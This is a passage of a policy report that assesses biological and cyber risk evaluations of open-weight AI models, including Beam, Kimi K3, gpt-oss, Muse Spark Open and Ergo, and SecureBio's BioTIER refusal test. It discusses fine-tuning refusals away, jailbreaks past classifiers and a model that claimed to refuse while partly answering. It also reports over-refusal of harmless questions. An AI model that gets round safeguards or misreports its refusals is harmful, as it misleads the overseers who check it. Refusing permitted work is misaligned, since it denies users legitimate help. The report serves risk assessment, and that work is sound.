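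Reflection chose that virus because it could cause a pandemic and because scientists had already reconstructed it and described the work, so participants did not need to invent anything. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, worked with two influenza researchers to write a marking scheme with 14 weighted criteria. The researchers left out several key steps so that the scheme would not help an attacker. A subject expert marked every plan.

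The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi K3 group 6.6, but all except one Beam user and two Kimi users scored zero. One of those two Kimi users scored 56, apparently out of 100, which was about 85 percent of that group's combined total.

Reflection AI acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant, yet concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't support that conclusion, because no group worked with only a search engine and there were too few participants. If one of ten participants scores above zero, an exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true proportion runs from 0.3 to 45 percent.

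Reflection treats the score of 56 as an outlier that distorts the average, but it may be the trial's most important result for a risk assessment, because assessors worry about rare successes. Someone with no scientific training got more than half the marks in five hours, using a model that is now free to download. It could have been luck, or the participant may have been unusually good at questioning a chatbot. Testing ten more people would have done little to show which explanation was right, and testing a few hundred would have cost far more.

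Refusals make the two models harder to compare. In the separate refusal test, Beam refused 62.9 percent of the requests related to catastrophic biological harm, while Kimi K3 was among the models that refused much less. Beam's users may have done worse because it refused to help them, even if it has as much knowledge as Kimi K3. Reflection doesn't report how often either model refused during the trial. If refusals explain the gap, training Beam not to refuse would shrink it.

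The trial has these faults, but the Future of Life Institute had found no such trial for any model in its index. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models. A practical laboratory trial can test manual skill and troubleshooting, which a written plan cannot.

### An outside judgment on hacking

To test hacking ability, Reflection used 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks. Forty tested single skills and ten were longer operations. Beam worked alone in an isolated system, with up to 1,000 commands per challenge. Irregular has not published the challenges, so Beam could not have memorised the solutions.

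The two best models in the comparison solved 31 challenges each. Beam solved nine of the 14 easy challenges and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the one expert challenge. It had the second-highest count on the 14 hard challenges, yet most of the other models solved all or nearly all of the easy ones. A model that does well on hard problems should have the skill for easy ones, so something else may have lowered Beam's score, such as refusals or trouble with the software that connected it to the test system. Reflection AI says it had not tuned that software for security work and that better software could raise the score materially. It doesn't say how often Beam refused.

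Beam did better than every Western open-weight model in the comparison. Reflection still rated it Limited, partly because comparable open-weight models had similar ability and some did better. A reader who compared Beam only with other American models might see that result differently.

Irregular also ran its own evaluation, in which Beam succeeded on 43 to 60 percent of individual tasks, depending on the category, and completed none of the long operations. Irregular judged that Beam could give skilled operators limited help on narrow tasks but, in the form tested, did not materially change the cyber threat.

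Outside specialists gave Reflection an overall judgment on hacking. For biology, outsiders supplied most of the inputs (SecureBio's tests, a marking scheme by influenza experts, and Gray Swan's attacks), and Reflection combined them into a final rating itself. Nothing in the report indicates that SecureBio or the influenza experts reviewed that rating. A company without its own biologists most needs help at this stage, because someone has to decide what it means when a model beats experts on a pathogen test but novices using it still mostly fail.

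### The version that Reflection did not test

Reflection does not describe any biological or cyber tests of a version of Beam fine-tuned to stop refusing. OpenAI had run such tests on gpt-oss more than a year earlier. The omission matters because Reflection published the weights under a permissive licence and supplied recipes for further training. Deutscher reports that the release included tools for measuring how customisation changes Beam's abilities and guardrails, so users can run some of these checks themselves, but only after the weights are public.

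The omission probably affects some results more than others. On World-Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9 percent of the time, and leaving out those refusals raises its score only from 37.9 to 39.8 percent, so removing refusals would add little to its score on that test. It could change the results of the novice trial a good deal, and perhaps the hacking results, and it would make most of the refusal scores irrelevant. Further training on biology or hacking data could also make Beam more capable, and none of Reflection's tests measured that.

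Reflection AI's job advertisement lists resistance to fine-tuning attacks among the most important research problems for open weights, but the Beam report includes no test of it and does not explain why. Lack of time may be one reason, since only 11 days passed between the announcement and the release.

Removing dangerous material from the training data would offer more lasting protection, but Reflection AI's statements about what it removed are hard to reconcile. It lists duplicates, personal information and sexual content as removed from the main training data, and says that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. In its discussion of hacking, it says it curates training data to exclude malware source code and collections of exploits. It makes no similar statement about biology. Yet in the conclusion, it credits "targeted pretraining filtering" for part of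 Beam's safety. The most likely reading is that Beam's training data had no filter designed for biological weapons, which would fit Beam's high score on the pathogen test.

### Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and the others

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users of its own service on 16 July 2026, and its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the full weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested K3's hacking ability and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Whether or not Moonshot intended it, the delay gave outsiders a chance to examine the model while the company could still withhold the weights.

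By the Frontier Model Forum's estimate, eleven days is about enough to test for specific bottlenecks, but not to run a proper trial with people. Moonshot had also announced its deadline at launch, before those results were out, just as Reflection promised to release Beam's weights while final evaluations were still running. Either company could have delayed after a bad result, but a public promise makes delay more embarrassing, and neither has said what result would have led it to delay.

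The launch post doesn't show whether Moonshot tested K3 for biological risk, because Moonshot left the details of evaluations to a technical report. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* says Moonshot has since released that report along with the weights. Any account of Moonshot's own biological or cyber testing would belong in the report.

The findings on Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral in the Future of Life Institute's index don't cover what the companies published with later models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The index did not include Moonshot, Reflection or Ai2.

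Z.ai comes closest to having a framework without published results. The company helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, but that does not commit it to following the framework. Z.ai may have applied some of it when security partners examined GLM-5.3. A published GLM assessment that used the framework's thresholds would show whether the company uses it to make decisions.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are capable enough that assessing their biological and cyber risk matters. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI found the two models did as well on narrow hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In Reflection's virology test, GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 percent, while human experts scored 21.1 percent.

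Outsiders therefore have biology scores for GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, whatever their developers have published. The scores come from Reflection, a competitor with an interest in the outcome, because Beam's rating looks better when its rivals look equally capable. But the exact-match tests leave little room for biased marking, and anyone with access to SecureBio's questions could repeat them on the public weights. Reflection's results came too late to affect the release of the three models, so they can't replace an assessment by Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

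## Experiments on modified open-weight models, and the argument from comparison

Reflection did not test a version of its model modified for misuse, but there is a published method for this, which OpenAI developed for gpt-oss in 2025. Wallace and colleagues objected that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm mainly by how often the released version refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker wouldn't keep using that version. The researchers asked instead how capable gpt-oss could become if someone retrained it for misuse, and whether the retrained model would exceed what people could already get from other models.

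### What OpenAI found when it modified gpt-oss

OpenAI tracks severe risks in three areas: biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The study left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and a little extra training was unlikely to change that. For the other two, Wallace and colleagues took a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, and trained it further with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

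They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Biology test | Human expert score | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
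|---|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Explaining failures in unpublished laboratory procedures | Set by 12 experts | Lower | Clearly above all three |
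| SecureBio's four outside tests, on average | Not used in the comparison | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |

Reflection later used SecureBio's four tests as the knowledge tests for Beam. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio finished its analysis, so DeepSeek was the only open-weight model in that part of the comparison.

The modified gpt-oss beat the experts on the long answers but not at finding mistakes in protocols. Most of its improvement in biology came from no longer refusing and from using a web browser. Without a browser, the released version did about as well as the best existing open-weight model on most tests.

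OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training data by about half. This made no clear difference, since gpt-oss did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without the cut. A developer therefore can't assume that light filtering makes a worst-case assessment unnecessary.

Training gpt-oss for hacking made much less difference. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, but its improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and it still performed below o3. No model got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because of ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too early.

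An attacker could also try many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. That may be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological ability available in open weights but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI used that finding in deciding to release the model. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, so the finding is not much use for judging a new release, but the method still applies.

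### Why few smaller developers could repeat it

The study's five authors thank other colleagues for help with training the model, designing the hacking tests and running the evaluations. The study also needed many biologists. For one test alone, people with doctorates wrote out more than 100 procedures they had used in the laboratory that nobody could find online. OpenAI kept 52 of them after checks, and 12 independent experts answered questions about them to provide a human score. OpenAI also had the Gryphon Scientific dataset and data from its own web-research product.

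The study does not report its cost. The seven-figure computing budget is what it assumed an attacker would have, so OpenAI may have spent more or less.

Reflection and Moonshot train very large models, so they probably have enough money and computing power for experiments like these. They would find it harder to get biologists, unpublished test questions and suitable training data at short notice. The hacking experiments are easier to copy because most of the challenges came from public competitions.

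A partial version would still be worth running. Most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding browsing, so OpenAI could have found much of it without expert-made training data. This may not be true of other models, but it suggests that a smaller developer should at least test a version that doesn't refuse and has web access.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) offers free software that tests a model with and without its safeguards, comparing its dangerous knowledge and how readily it complies with dangerous requests. On a single eight-chip server, the software can handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters, which includes gpt-oss-120b but not Beam.

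### What Meta and Amazon published

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an assessment closer to what a smaller developer could manage. Code World Model is a 32-billion-parameter open-weight model for programming. Meta compared it with three other open-weight models and concluded that it posed no severe risks beyond those already present. The table shows how many hacking tasks each model solved at least once in ten attempts.

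| Hacking test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 public challenges | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Hack The Box, 10 practice machines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's private tasks, 12 software flaws to exploit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In biology, Code World Model scored at or below the level of the other three. Meta used public benchmarks, tests from SecureBio and some private tests of its own.

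Meta did not test a modified version because it assumed that the person misusing the model would not be an expert in developing language models. This assumption is weak for open weights because, as Tse and colleagues pointed out, one expert can modify the model for everyone else. Meta acknowledged the gap and said it intended to explore such tests in future. It had also noticed models describing how to solve a challenge instead of solving it, perhaps because of their safety training. Testing a modified version would have helped show whether they could solve it.

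Muse Spark Open is a much more capable model, and its case is harder to follow. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (June 2026) assessed a closed model from the same family. Consultants from Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio helped Meta with threat modelling and interpreting the results. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological catastrophe, so it rated the unprotected model "high risk". It then lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" because of safeguards that included refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of suspicious users. It did not test a version retrained for misuse, because users had no access to the weights.

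Little of that reasoning applies to an open-weight release, where Meta can't rely on the monitoring or the refusals. Yet in October, Meta released the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, under the name Muse Spark Open. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), the release included support for further training.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model received additional safety training and met the company's thresholds for release. Meta put the detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Meta does not explain in the announcement how it could do without the monitoring it had relied on in June. It may have found version 1.2 less dangerous without safeguards, or it may have given more weight to what other open-weight models could already do. If the second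 explanation is right, its decision depended much more on the argument from comparison.

Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary for security and performance reasons.

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. The scores that Amazon (2026) published at launch measure how useful the model is for coding, science and office work, but not how much it would help someone make a weapon or attack a network. The model card is the natural place to report results on those risks.

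Amazon has the staff to produce them. In January, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) in its Responsible AI group evaluated Nova 2.0 Lite, a closed model, for risks that included weapons and offensive hacking. They used the company's safety framework, in which Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" for any frontier model that crosses a fixed capability threshold. A similar report on Ergo would have to explain which safeguards still work after people download the weights.

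### The argument from comparison

OpenAI, Meta and Reflection have all relied partly on the argument that keeping a new model private prevents very little harm if the model would help an attacker no more than the best open-weight model already available to download. Releasing it, they argue, benefits researchers, businesses and people who defend networks.

Let *B* be the help an attacker can get from the best tool already available, and *N* the help from the new model. The release then adds only *N* − *B*, or nothing if *B* is larger. This argument works even if the existing model is unsafe, as long as it is available.

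The argument from comparison is a good one when the two models are equivalent. It suits a company without specialists, because finding out whether its model scores higher than Kimi K3 is easier than working out how much the model would help a terrorist.

But equal scores don't always mean equal usefulness to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had considered only test scores, and that models might also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune and how often they make things up. Code World Model solved as many Cybench challenges as Qwen3-Coder with one fifteenth of the parameters, so it needs much less memory. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers. A model that doesn't raise the highest score can still make that level of ability available to more people.

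The argument also doesn't help the developer of the most capable open-weight model, because no equally capable model is available to download. That developer could point to closed models, which are usually stronger, but safeguards keep attackers from freely using those models' full abilities. OpenAI allowed for this in its biology tests by comparing gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, which served as an upper limit on what a clever attacker might get out of o3.

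### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Recent estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about three months to about seven. The most detailed is UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which matched each open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) also estimated the gap in cybersecurity. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) used general benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis.

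| Estimate | What it covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Leading open-weight models | 6 to 7 months |
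| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmarks | Amazon Ergo, the best American model | About 6 months |

These figures differ partly because they measure different abilities. A model can be good at programming and office work, which count for a lot in general benchmarks, without being equally good at breaking into networks. UK AISI found a larger gap on long attacks than on single skills, though it considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also could not tell whether a model that got stuck lacked hacking skill or just the ability to carry out a long plan.

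The measured lag depends on the choice of test, even within one field. Amazon's launch figures show Kimi K3.1 Pro scoring 77.9 percent on DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 71.3. On Amazon's private test of software engineering, Kimi scored 58.6 percent and Opus 85.3. Someone using only the first test would conclude there was no lag. Private tests are harder to prepare for, so they may better show how a model handles unfamiliar work, but Amazon chose this one and Ergo does well on it.

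The estimates also cover different models. UK AISI published its results before Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 or K3.1 Pro. A lag measured in months also depends on how fast closed models were improving. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and the open-weight models in its study matched closed models from before those jumps. Epoch AI's longer estimate three months later could reflect the time that open-weight developers need to catch up, although differences in method could also explain why it was longer.

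UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability had narrowed by mid-2026. Its estimates probably slightly understate open-weight models' abilities, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

None of the estimates is specific to biology, but SecureBio's tests allow a rough comparison. In its June report, Meta scored OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 at 51.9 percent on molecular biology and 49.5 percent on virology. Reflection later measured 59.3 percent for Kimi K3 on molecular biology and 56.4 percent for GLM-5.2 on virology. On the pathogen test, GPT-5.4 scored 63 percent and Beam scored 61 percent, the best result among the open-weight models Reflection tested. Different companies ran these tests, and Reflection left out virology questions with images, so the scores can't show how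 many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but they do suggest that the lag is short.

UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A few months is not long enough to develop and stockpile a vaccine, so a short lag is a poor reason to consider an open-weight release harmless.

### Where the comparison can go wrong

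A fair comparison has to treat both models alike or overstate the risk of the one being assessed. OpenAI modified gpt-oss but not its open-weight rivals, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. This makes OpenAI's finding of little added risk more convincing. Reflection compared Beam with rivals that mostly refused less, without modifying any of them, so its comparison may have made Beam look safer than it would be after modification.

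Small tests can easily miss real differences between models. Code World Model solved a quarter of the 40 Cybench challenges. At that success rate, two models would have to differ by about 19 percentage points before the gap exceeded the usual 95 percent margin of error, if their results were independent. The true margin is somewhat smaller because both models attempt the same challenges, but a developer could still miss a substantial increase. A developer that wants to show its model adds little should state the largest increase its tests could have missed.

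Another problem is that the baseline may never have been assessed. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, and Casper and colleagues found that DeepSeek's documentation for R1 covered none of the five safeguards they looked for. Meta then used gpt-oss as one of its baselines for Code World Model, and Reflection compared Beam with 12 open models, including gpt-oss. The later developer can run the missing benchmarks on the older model, as OpenAI did. But those scores only show that the two models are similar, so if the older model should never have been released, the comparison gives a reason to release another one like it.

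The comparison also doesn't limit the total increase across releases. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on some test of dangerous ability, and developers consider an increase of up to 5 points too small to matter. If five developers in turn each release a model that scores 5 points above the last, every release passes, but the top score rises from 40 to 65. A fixed limit of 60 would have stopped the fifth release.

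The example is invented, but 5 points is about the gap between the modified gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests. Actual scores have risen faster than in the example. On SecureBio's virology test, Meta measured 26.1 percent for the open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick and 41.6 percent for Kimi K2.5, a later open-weight model. Reflection measured 56.4 percent for GLM-5.2. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single release making a clear jump, and recommended that developers consider absolute risk too.

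If the rule allowed no increase, releases that followed it would never raise the level. The level rises only because some releases add "little" and some developers don't follow the rule. The most important number in a comparative assessment is therefore the largest increase that counts as "little", and developers that use the argument rarely state it.

### The case for a fixed limit

Defenders of comparison argue persuasively that once several equally capable models are public, one developer's restraint changes almost nothing. Attackers and the developer's legitimate users will download another model, perhaps from a company with weaker safeguards. Ergo, for example, scores 38 on Artificial Analysis's general index, below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). If Kimi's dangerous abilities also exceeded Ergo's, withholding Ergo would have protected nobody.

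The reply works for developers that are behind, but not for the leading developer, whose release gives attackers something new and becomes the baseline for everyone else. It is also weaker for a developer that is slightly ahead in one dangerous skill, even if its model is mediocre overall. Beam, for example, ranked eighth of 13 on molecular biology but first, by a small margin, on the pathogen test.

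A fixed limit sets a level of help that no open-weight model should exceed, whatever else people can download, so it would apply to the leading developer too. OpenAI's "High" level, Meta's "high risk" level and Amazon's thresholds are all meant to describe such a limit, though companies can satisfy them by adding safeguards to closed models.

Fixed and comparative standards can already lead to different conclusions about similar models. Muse Spark Contemplating scored 51.9 percent on virology and 60.9 percent on pathogens, and Meta could not rule out that it was high risk without safeguards. Beam scored 52 and 61 percent, and Reflection rated it Limited, partly based on how similar open-weight models perform. The scores don't prove that either company was wrong, because their tests differed and Meta also used other evidence. But it would be hard to defend both conclusions under the same fixed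 standard, because anyone can remove Beam's safeguards.

The main difficulty with a fixed limit is deciding where to set it and whether a model has crossed it. Both decisions require specialists whom smaller developers lack. Even Meta, with help from four outside organisations, concluded only that it could not rule out high risk. If open-weight models have already crossed the limit, the argument about lone restraint applies again to every model at or below their level, and the limit would mostly affect models above that level.

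It probably makes sense for a smaller developer to compare its model with the baseline while both are clearly weak, and to bring in specialists once the baseline approaches a level that worries them. This requires someone to have measured the baseline properly after modification. One careful study of the strongest open-weight models would serve every developer with weaker models, but no small company has much reason to pay for it alone.

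## Hired and independent evaluators

A small company can ask outside evaluators to study its model. Evaluators can supply tests, run them, or interpret the results, but developers often get only some of these services, as Reflection did for biology.

### What a developer can get

Ready-made tests require the least work from the evaluator. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio licenses its tests to several leading developers and forbids them to train their models on the questions. SecureBio also keeps some questions private and compares a model's scores on the private and shared questions, which could show that a model had memorised the shared answers.

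Evaluators can also help before training starts. According to Mueller and Donoughe, SecureBio has supplied datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics for filtering training data, which developers used in several frontier models.

Expert questioning is harder to turn into a ready-made product. In April 2026, three SecureBio scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. In these conversations and in its automated tests, SecureBio found that the model sometimes said it was refusing and then gave part of the answer anyway. Software that checks only for refusals could record such a reply as safe.

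Other evaluators run studies with human participants, or review tests that the developer has already run.

SecureBio's published principles for this work don't include prices or waiting times, but the GPT-5.5 assessment gives some idea of the effort. SecureBio had access to the model for eight days. At an assumed rate of $500 an hour, its experts' 22 hours of conversation would cost $11,000, which a start-up much smaller than Reflection could afford. Writing good tests and keeping such experts on staff probably cost far more, and the evaluator has to recover that money from someone.

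Developers may find it harder to find an evaluator with free time than to pay one. SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025, but Mueller and Donoughe also list contracts with CAISI and the EU's AI Office. Under the EU contract, SecureBio will spend three years on biological evaluations in a consortium with members including Nemesys Insights. Developers therefore compete with governments for some specialists. SecureBio also reserves the right to decline an evaluation if protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate, which could rule out a small company with poor security.

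### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

The best-documented engagement is with OpenAI, a large developer of closed models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of each stage in its assessment of the company's latest flagship model.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a smaller developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio got access to the model | A nearly finished model three weeks before release |
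| 30 October | SecureBio gave OpenAI its first findings | Someone who can understand them and act on them |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplied updated versions | Staff who can change the model's refusals within a week |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivered its final report | A release date that can still move |
| 17 November | OpenAI released the model | |

OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous biology requests. SecureBio received versions with both protections, a version with the classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" version with neither. The tests showed how well each protection worked without the other.

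The model's biological ability had changed little. It scored about 61 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, three points above the earlier GPT-6 Astra, while experts scored 21.6 percent. It did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on the pathogen test but worse on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. On a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the railfree version scored 69.8 percent, compared with 72.8 percent for the railfree GPT-6 Astra.

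SecureBio considered the refusals more important. With the classifiers off, the first version SecureBio received refused 2.1 percent of the requests for help evading DNA checks, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. Sometimes the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped, but a user could apply the same method to the dangerous sequence.

An ordinary user would not have noticed the problem, and SecureBio would have missed it by testing only the finished product, because the versions with classifiers blocked every request. But a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request on this test even without classifiers.

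### What changes when the weights are public

A company like Reflection AI could support most of these steps. An open-weight developer should find it easier than OpenAI to share an unreleased model, because it plans to publish the weights anyway and so would lose less from a leak. It can make a version without guardrails by training the refusals away or by saving a copy before safety training. The version of Beam that Reflection trained mainly for ability might have been a good starting point, but the company doesn't describe any outside test of it.

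The time requirement is harder to meet. OpenAI gave SecureBio access 22 days before release. Reflection and Moonshot each left 11 days between announcing a model and publishing its weights, although their evaluators may have started earlier. A developer also needs time to check that changing what the model refuses has not damaged its other abilities.

Even a successful fix like OpenAI's protects an open-weight model less, because an attacker can undo it. The railfree score therefore matters more than the refusal rate, and nobody can lower that score much in a week. Filtering the training data could lower it, but the developer must do this before the main training run. An open-weight developer would benefit most from hiring a biosecurity evaluator twice, first to help filter the data and then to test a railfree version.

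If the later test went badly, the developer could still delay the release or offer the model only through its own service.

### Outsiders who judge the result

Amazon used outside evaluators for Nova 2.0 Lite, a closed model. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nemesys Insights ran a study with nearly 800 participants to test whether the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nemesys concluded that the model was below Amazon's threshold, which a model crosses if it enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon.

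Nova 2.0 Lite had scored 29 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, above the expert virologists' average of 22.1 percent. Amazon therefore faced the same problem as Reflection in interpreting the score, but outside evaluators judged its model by what people could do with it.

The Nemesys study also found that Nova helped people with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring. Neither measure would cover downloaded copies of an open-weight model such as Ergo.

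Krishna and colleagues don't report how large the radiological effect was or what help the comparison group had, so readers have to trust Nemesys's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence.

METR reviewed Amazon's own work on whether Nova could automate AI research. That risk is different from biology or hacking, but an evaluator could review biological results in the same way. METR relied mainly on test scores and transcripts from Amazon, which also provided information to help rule out that the tests had badly underestimated the model. METR concluded that Nova was below the threshold, and the paper quotes METR's statement. The paper names no outside reviewer for Amazon's hacking tests.

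The table compares what outsiders did for Nova and for Beam, the clearest case of a smaller open-weight developer that has named its evaluators.

| Model | Evaluator | What it delivered | Who judged the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | SecureBio | Biology tests, which Reflection ran | Reflection |
| Beam | Nemesys Insights | Marking scheme for a trial with 20 people | Reflection |
| Beam | Gray Swan | Automated attempts to get harmful help | Reflection |
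| Beam | Irregular | Hacking challenges and a separate evaluation of its own | Irregular and Reflection |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | Nemesys Insights | Study with nearly 800 people | Nemesys Insights |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | METR | Review of Amazon's tests on automating AI research | METR |

A review like METR's would suit a developer that can run biology tests but can't interpret them. Reflection could have sent its scores, its transcripts and the novices' plans to a biosecurity specialist and asked for a short written opinion. This would probably take days rather than months. But reviewers see only what the developer sends them, so they also need to know which tests it ran but didn't share results from.

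### Tests that developers did not order

Biosecurity researchers test open-weight models without being asked, and they also test closed models through the companies' paid services. SecureBio publishes its scores for models from nine companies on a dashboard, where smaller developers can compare them with their own results for free.

SecureBio's widest test of safeguards is BioTIER, the refusal test that Reflection later used on Beam. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, gave 52 models from ten developers 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with doctorates. The prompts fall into three sets:

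- **Catastrophe Avoidance:** 249 requests for the most dangerous information, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Models should refuse these for all general users.
- **Biomedical Dual-Use:** 149 requests about legitimate research that someone could misuse. Models should refuse the general public but may answer verified researchers.
- **Related Biology:** 144 harmless questions, some of which sound alarming. Models should always answer them.

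The researchers gave each model every prompt ten times. A jury of three other models then classified each reply by whether it contained what the user had asked for. The table shows how often some of the models refused the 398 prompts in the two dangerous sets.

| Model | Weights | Dangerous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2% |
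| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 37.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Below 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% |

No open-weight model refused even half of the dangerous prompts. Some older closed models also did badly, so keeping weights closed does not guarantee strong refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was so cautious that it answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98 percent.

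DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts. Adding answers from five other models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

That argument also needs evidence about capability, which BioTIER doesn't provide. Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive reply as an answer, even if it was wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 30 percent of the dangerous prompts, but it knows much less biology than current models. A low refusal rate is most worrying when the model also scores well on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro do, according to Reflection's results.

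BioTIER also uses single requests without jailbreaks, so a high score doesn't show that a model can withstand a persistent attacker.

### How long a result stays valid, and who measured it

Marshall and colleagues retested four closed models on 2 July 2026, weeks after the first test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 percent, apparently because Google had added blocking outside the model. GPT-5.5's rate had fallen by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's by 12, while Claude Opus 4.8's had barely changed.

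An advantage of open weights is that a downloaded copy doesn't change unless someone modifies it, so the developer's later updates don't make an evaluator's results for that copy out of date.

Two organisations can still get different scores from the same weights. Reflection AI reported that gpt-oss-120b refused 61.3 percent of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, 14 percentage points more than SecureBio had found. The two used different models as the jury, and Reflection's jury included gpt-oss-120b itself. Reflection also counted empty answers as refusals, while SecureBio first checked whether the model's reasoning contained the forbidden material.

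It isn't clear how much each difference contributed, but Beam's 64.6 percent does not belong in SecureBio's ranking, because Reflection measured it. If SecureBio's method lowered Beam's score as much as it lowered gpt-oss-120b's, Beam would refuse only about half of the dangerous prompts. A developer that buys a good test and runs it itself may therefore get a different result than the test's makers would.

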